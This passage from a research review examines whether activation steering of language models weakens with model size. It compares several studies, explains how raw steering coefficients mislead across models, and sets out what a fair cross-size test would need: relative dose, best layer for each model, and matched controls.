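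Four faults and four ways of computing the direction gave 16 settings. The correlation between model size and usefulness was negative in 14 of them, which with only two models just means that the smaller one had the higher average. The smaller model was significantly better in eight settings and the larger in two. These settings are not independent, since the four methods used the same examples and the same two models. Deshpande and colleagues used the same ten coefficients for both models and compared results over the whole range. If the larger model needed larger coefficients, it would have lost this comparison even if its best result was as good. The researchers limit their conclusion to these two models.

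A blog post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes an informal test of steering Gemma 3 models to answer that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, so they had no window under Liu's control-window law. On two further questions, tested only on the three smallest models, the window again shrank with size. But larger models probably encode such facts more firmly, so the task itself may get harder, and the author suspects something similar. Gemma 3 may also be an unusual family, given how early Gemma-3-4B collapsed in Liu's tests. In the comments, a researcher who instead steers models through their weights reports no clear barrier between 270 million and 12 billion parameters.

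Resistance can also appear partway through an answer. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models with SAE features unrelated to the question. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked about probability while steered with a feature for body positions, it began by discussing standing and sitting. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although the steering continued. During steering, it restarted and improved its answer 3.8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials.

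McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100. This avoids the problem of a fixed coefficient because steering disrupted all the models to a similar degree. But they steered the 70-billion-parameter model at 41% of its depth and the others at 48% to 62%, and the directions for the largest model came from an SAE trained on a different layer. They say they cannot separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. Recoveries were also too rare to explain a large fall in the average effect of steering, although a prompt telling the model to get back on track raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%.

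### Signs that steering still works

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found no such decline in five Pythia models. Using 23 pairs of words, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood", Billa measured how much steering raised the probability of the target word.

| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable pairs, out of 23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
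| Mean rise in probability (percentage points) | 1.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The mean effect more than tripled between the smallest and largest models, but all of that increase came between the smallest model and the one with 410 million parameters, which responded slightly more than the one with 6.9 billion. The results are therefore better evidence that steering didn't weaken over this 17-fold range of sizes than that it grew stronger.

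The count of steerable pairs is also a prediction rather than a measured success rate. Billa applied the output head directly to the residual stream at each layer, and counted a pair as steerable if the right word came out on more than 10% of prompts at some layer. Across pairs, this accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the measured effect of steering in the two largest Pythia models, but only 0.42 in the smallest. Larger models probably also know more of the answers, which would make them easier to steer.

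UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* quotes another team's observation that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of that team's work, added vectors of length 1 at every layer and chose the coefficient separately for each concept and model, so a fixed coefficient shouldn't explain the observation. But if the larger models were also the newer ones, better training could explain it just as well as size could.

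### One coefficient in two models

Both trends could come from the unit of measurement. A coefficient says how many copies of the steering vector researchers add, but the vector's length and the stream's length both differ between models. The relative dose is

$$g = \frac{|\alpha|\,|\mathbf{v}|}{|\mathbf{r}|}$$

which is the ratio Liu used for single neurons, with the steering vector in place of the neuron's write direction.

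Suppose that model A has a stream of length 100 and a steering vector of length 27, while model B has a stream of length 200 and a vector of length 24. Suppose also that both respond identically to pushes of the same relative size, with the behaviour changing when the push reaches 20% of the stream's length and the text collapsing at 100%.

| Coefficient | Relative dose in A | Result in A | Relative dose in B | Result in B |
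|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | Behaviour changes | 12% | No effect |
| 2.25 | 61% | Behaviour changes | 27% | Behaviour changes |
| 4 | 108% | Text collapses | 48% | Behaviour changes |

At a coefficient of 1, only model A seems steerable, and at 4, only model B does. If B is the larger model, someone who tested only at 1 would wrongly conclude that large models resist steering, and someone who tested only at 4 would wrongly conclude that only large models can be steered.

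The doses of 12% and 27% come from *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026), which measured how much of the stream the same raw coefficient displaced in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These were the smallest and largest doses, and the dose had no steady relation to model size. When the paper used raw coefficients at a fixed layer and measured the probability of the first token, steering appeared to grow steadily stronger with size.

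Correcting any one of three things removed that trend: the unit of dose, the measure of success, or the fixed choice of layer and strength. The unit therefore contributed to the trend but could not have produced it alone.

For their main test, Wu and colleagues set doses relative to the stream's length. They used some of their 24 concepts to choose the layer and strength, and scored the rest. The score measured how much steering towards a concept, such as Paris, raised the log-probability of related words relative to words for a control, such as Tokyo. From the smallest model to the largest, the average scores were 9.4, 17.2, 6.9, 13.2 and 13.1. The slope was +0.31 per doubling of model size (95% confidence interval −0.11 to +0.73), so the trend was not significant.

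The effect of model size is much more uncertain than that interval implies. Wu and colleagues calculated the interval by resampling concepts, which leaves out differences between training runs. Fitting a line to the five model averages gives a margin of about ±4 per doubling of model size, so there could be a substantial trend in either direction.

Steering also worked in all five of their models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the Llama 3 family, the effect was 11.0 at 1 billion parameters, 13.1 at 3 billion, 11.0 at 8 billion and 4.5 at 70 billion. The drop at 70 billion could reflect a coarser search rather than resistance, since they tried six combinations of layer and strength in the largest models and a finer grid in the smaller ones, and may have missed the best setting. They treat the large-model results only as evidence that steering still has an effect.

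### What a fair test needs

A fair test should use several sizes of one model family. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Results varied widely, and many models showed no improvement. Even within a family, each size is a separate training run, so the test also needs many behaviours. Wu and colleagues estimate that they would have needed three to four times as many concepts or models to rule out a slope of +0.3.

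Steering strength should be set relative to the length of the residual stream vector. According to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), one method needed coefficients over 20 times smaller in LLaMA-3.2-3B than in Qwen3-1.7B or Gemma-2-2B. The vector's average length at a layer is enough to put models on a common scale, but *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes scaling the steering at each token to the vector's length there.

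Equal relative doses may still do unequal damage, as Gemma-3-4B's early collapse shows, so it is better to sweep the dose and compare the models' best results at the same level of damage. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj chose the coefficient that changed a behaviour most without lowering any of three ability scores by more than a set limit, then tested that setting unchanged on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With three points, 72.7% did. A setting that looks safe on the data used to choose it can therefore fail on new data, so a comparison of model sizes should use the results on new questions.

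Researchers also have to find the best layer separately for each model. Steering refusal in Llama 2 worked best about 40% of the way through the layers, while steering Wu and colleagues' concepts in Qwen3 worked best at about 80%. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa could turn answers about London into answers about Paris at layer 22 of 26, but not at the middle layer. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports that hundreds of concepts seemed impossible to steer until the researchers changed the tokens and layers from which they computed the vector. Testing at a single fixed depth could therefore make models of one size look resistant when they can be steered at another layer.

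A comparison across model sizes should test every model on the same behaviours and use the same judge. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, steering produced personality traits slightly better than prompting did (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) but was far worse at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). If a small model were tested on traits and a large one on public figures, the gap in scores would look like a strong effect of size. The paper also found, for a vegan persona, that vectors computed from more examples worked at higher coefficients, so every model's vectors should be computed from the same number of examples. The comparison should also account for how often each model shows the behaviour without steering, since a behaviour that is already common has little room to increase.

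Steering tests need random vectors of the same length as a control, but these may not be enough, so a fair test should also include vectors for unrelated behaviours. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares a steering vector for one task with vectors of equal length for other tasks. In a Llama model, the vector for the correct task had a normalised effect of 0.82, and none of the others exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, the correct vector scored 0.54, but three vectors for other tasks scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A random vector scored only 0.18, so the effect in Qwen would have looked specific to the task if that had been the only control.

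Finally, researchers should test neurons, learned features and dense vectors side by side in each model. What matters for superposition is the ratio

$$R = \frac{\text{effect of neurons}}{\text{effect of the dense vector}}$$

at equal damage. Suppose that neurons score 8 in a small model and 4 in a large one. If the dense vector falls from 16 to 8, $R$ stays at 0.5 and the large model is simply harder to steer. If the dense vector stays at 16, $R$ falls to 0.25, and the problem is specific to neurons. Learned features would then show whether a dictionary can recover the lost control.

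The ratio also removes some of the noise between training runs. Dense steering had an effect of 17.2 in Qwen3-1.7B and 6.9 in Qwen3-4B, probably for reasons that have little to do with size. If steering neurons also has a weaker effect in Qwen3-4B for the same reasons, the ratio of the two effects will cancel much of the difference.

### How close the studies come

Each of the four main comparisons of model size used the same behaviours and measures for all its models, but none meets all the other conditions.

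| Study | Sizes in one family | Relative dose | Best layer for each model | Random controls | Steered with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | 3 | No | Yes | No | Dense vectors |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 2 | No | Used all layers | No | Dense vectors |
| Billa | 5 | No | Yes | No | Dense vectors |
| Wu and colleagues | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Dense vectors, some single neurons |

Luo and colleagues' study of Gemma-2 matched SAE features and dense steering by relative dose, but did not include neurons.

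Wu and colleagues come closest, but they treat neurons only briefly. Holding the neuron most selective for a concept at a high value damaged the text without producing the concept, while steering along a dense direction produced it. They chose each neuron for how well it detects a concept, which is a poor guide to whether it can control that concept. The neurons' selectivity also fell by more than half on new examples.

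Much of the material for a fair test already exists. Qwen-Scope provides SAEs for Qwen models of several sizes, and Wu and colleagues have released their stimuli and code for dense steering. The test still needs a search for neurons that control behaviour in the same models, with doses measured on the same scale. Gemma 3 also has SAEs for several sizes, but its extra normalisation makes it a riskier choice.
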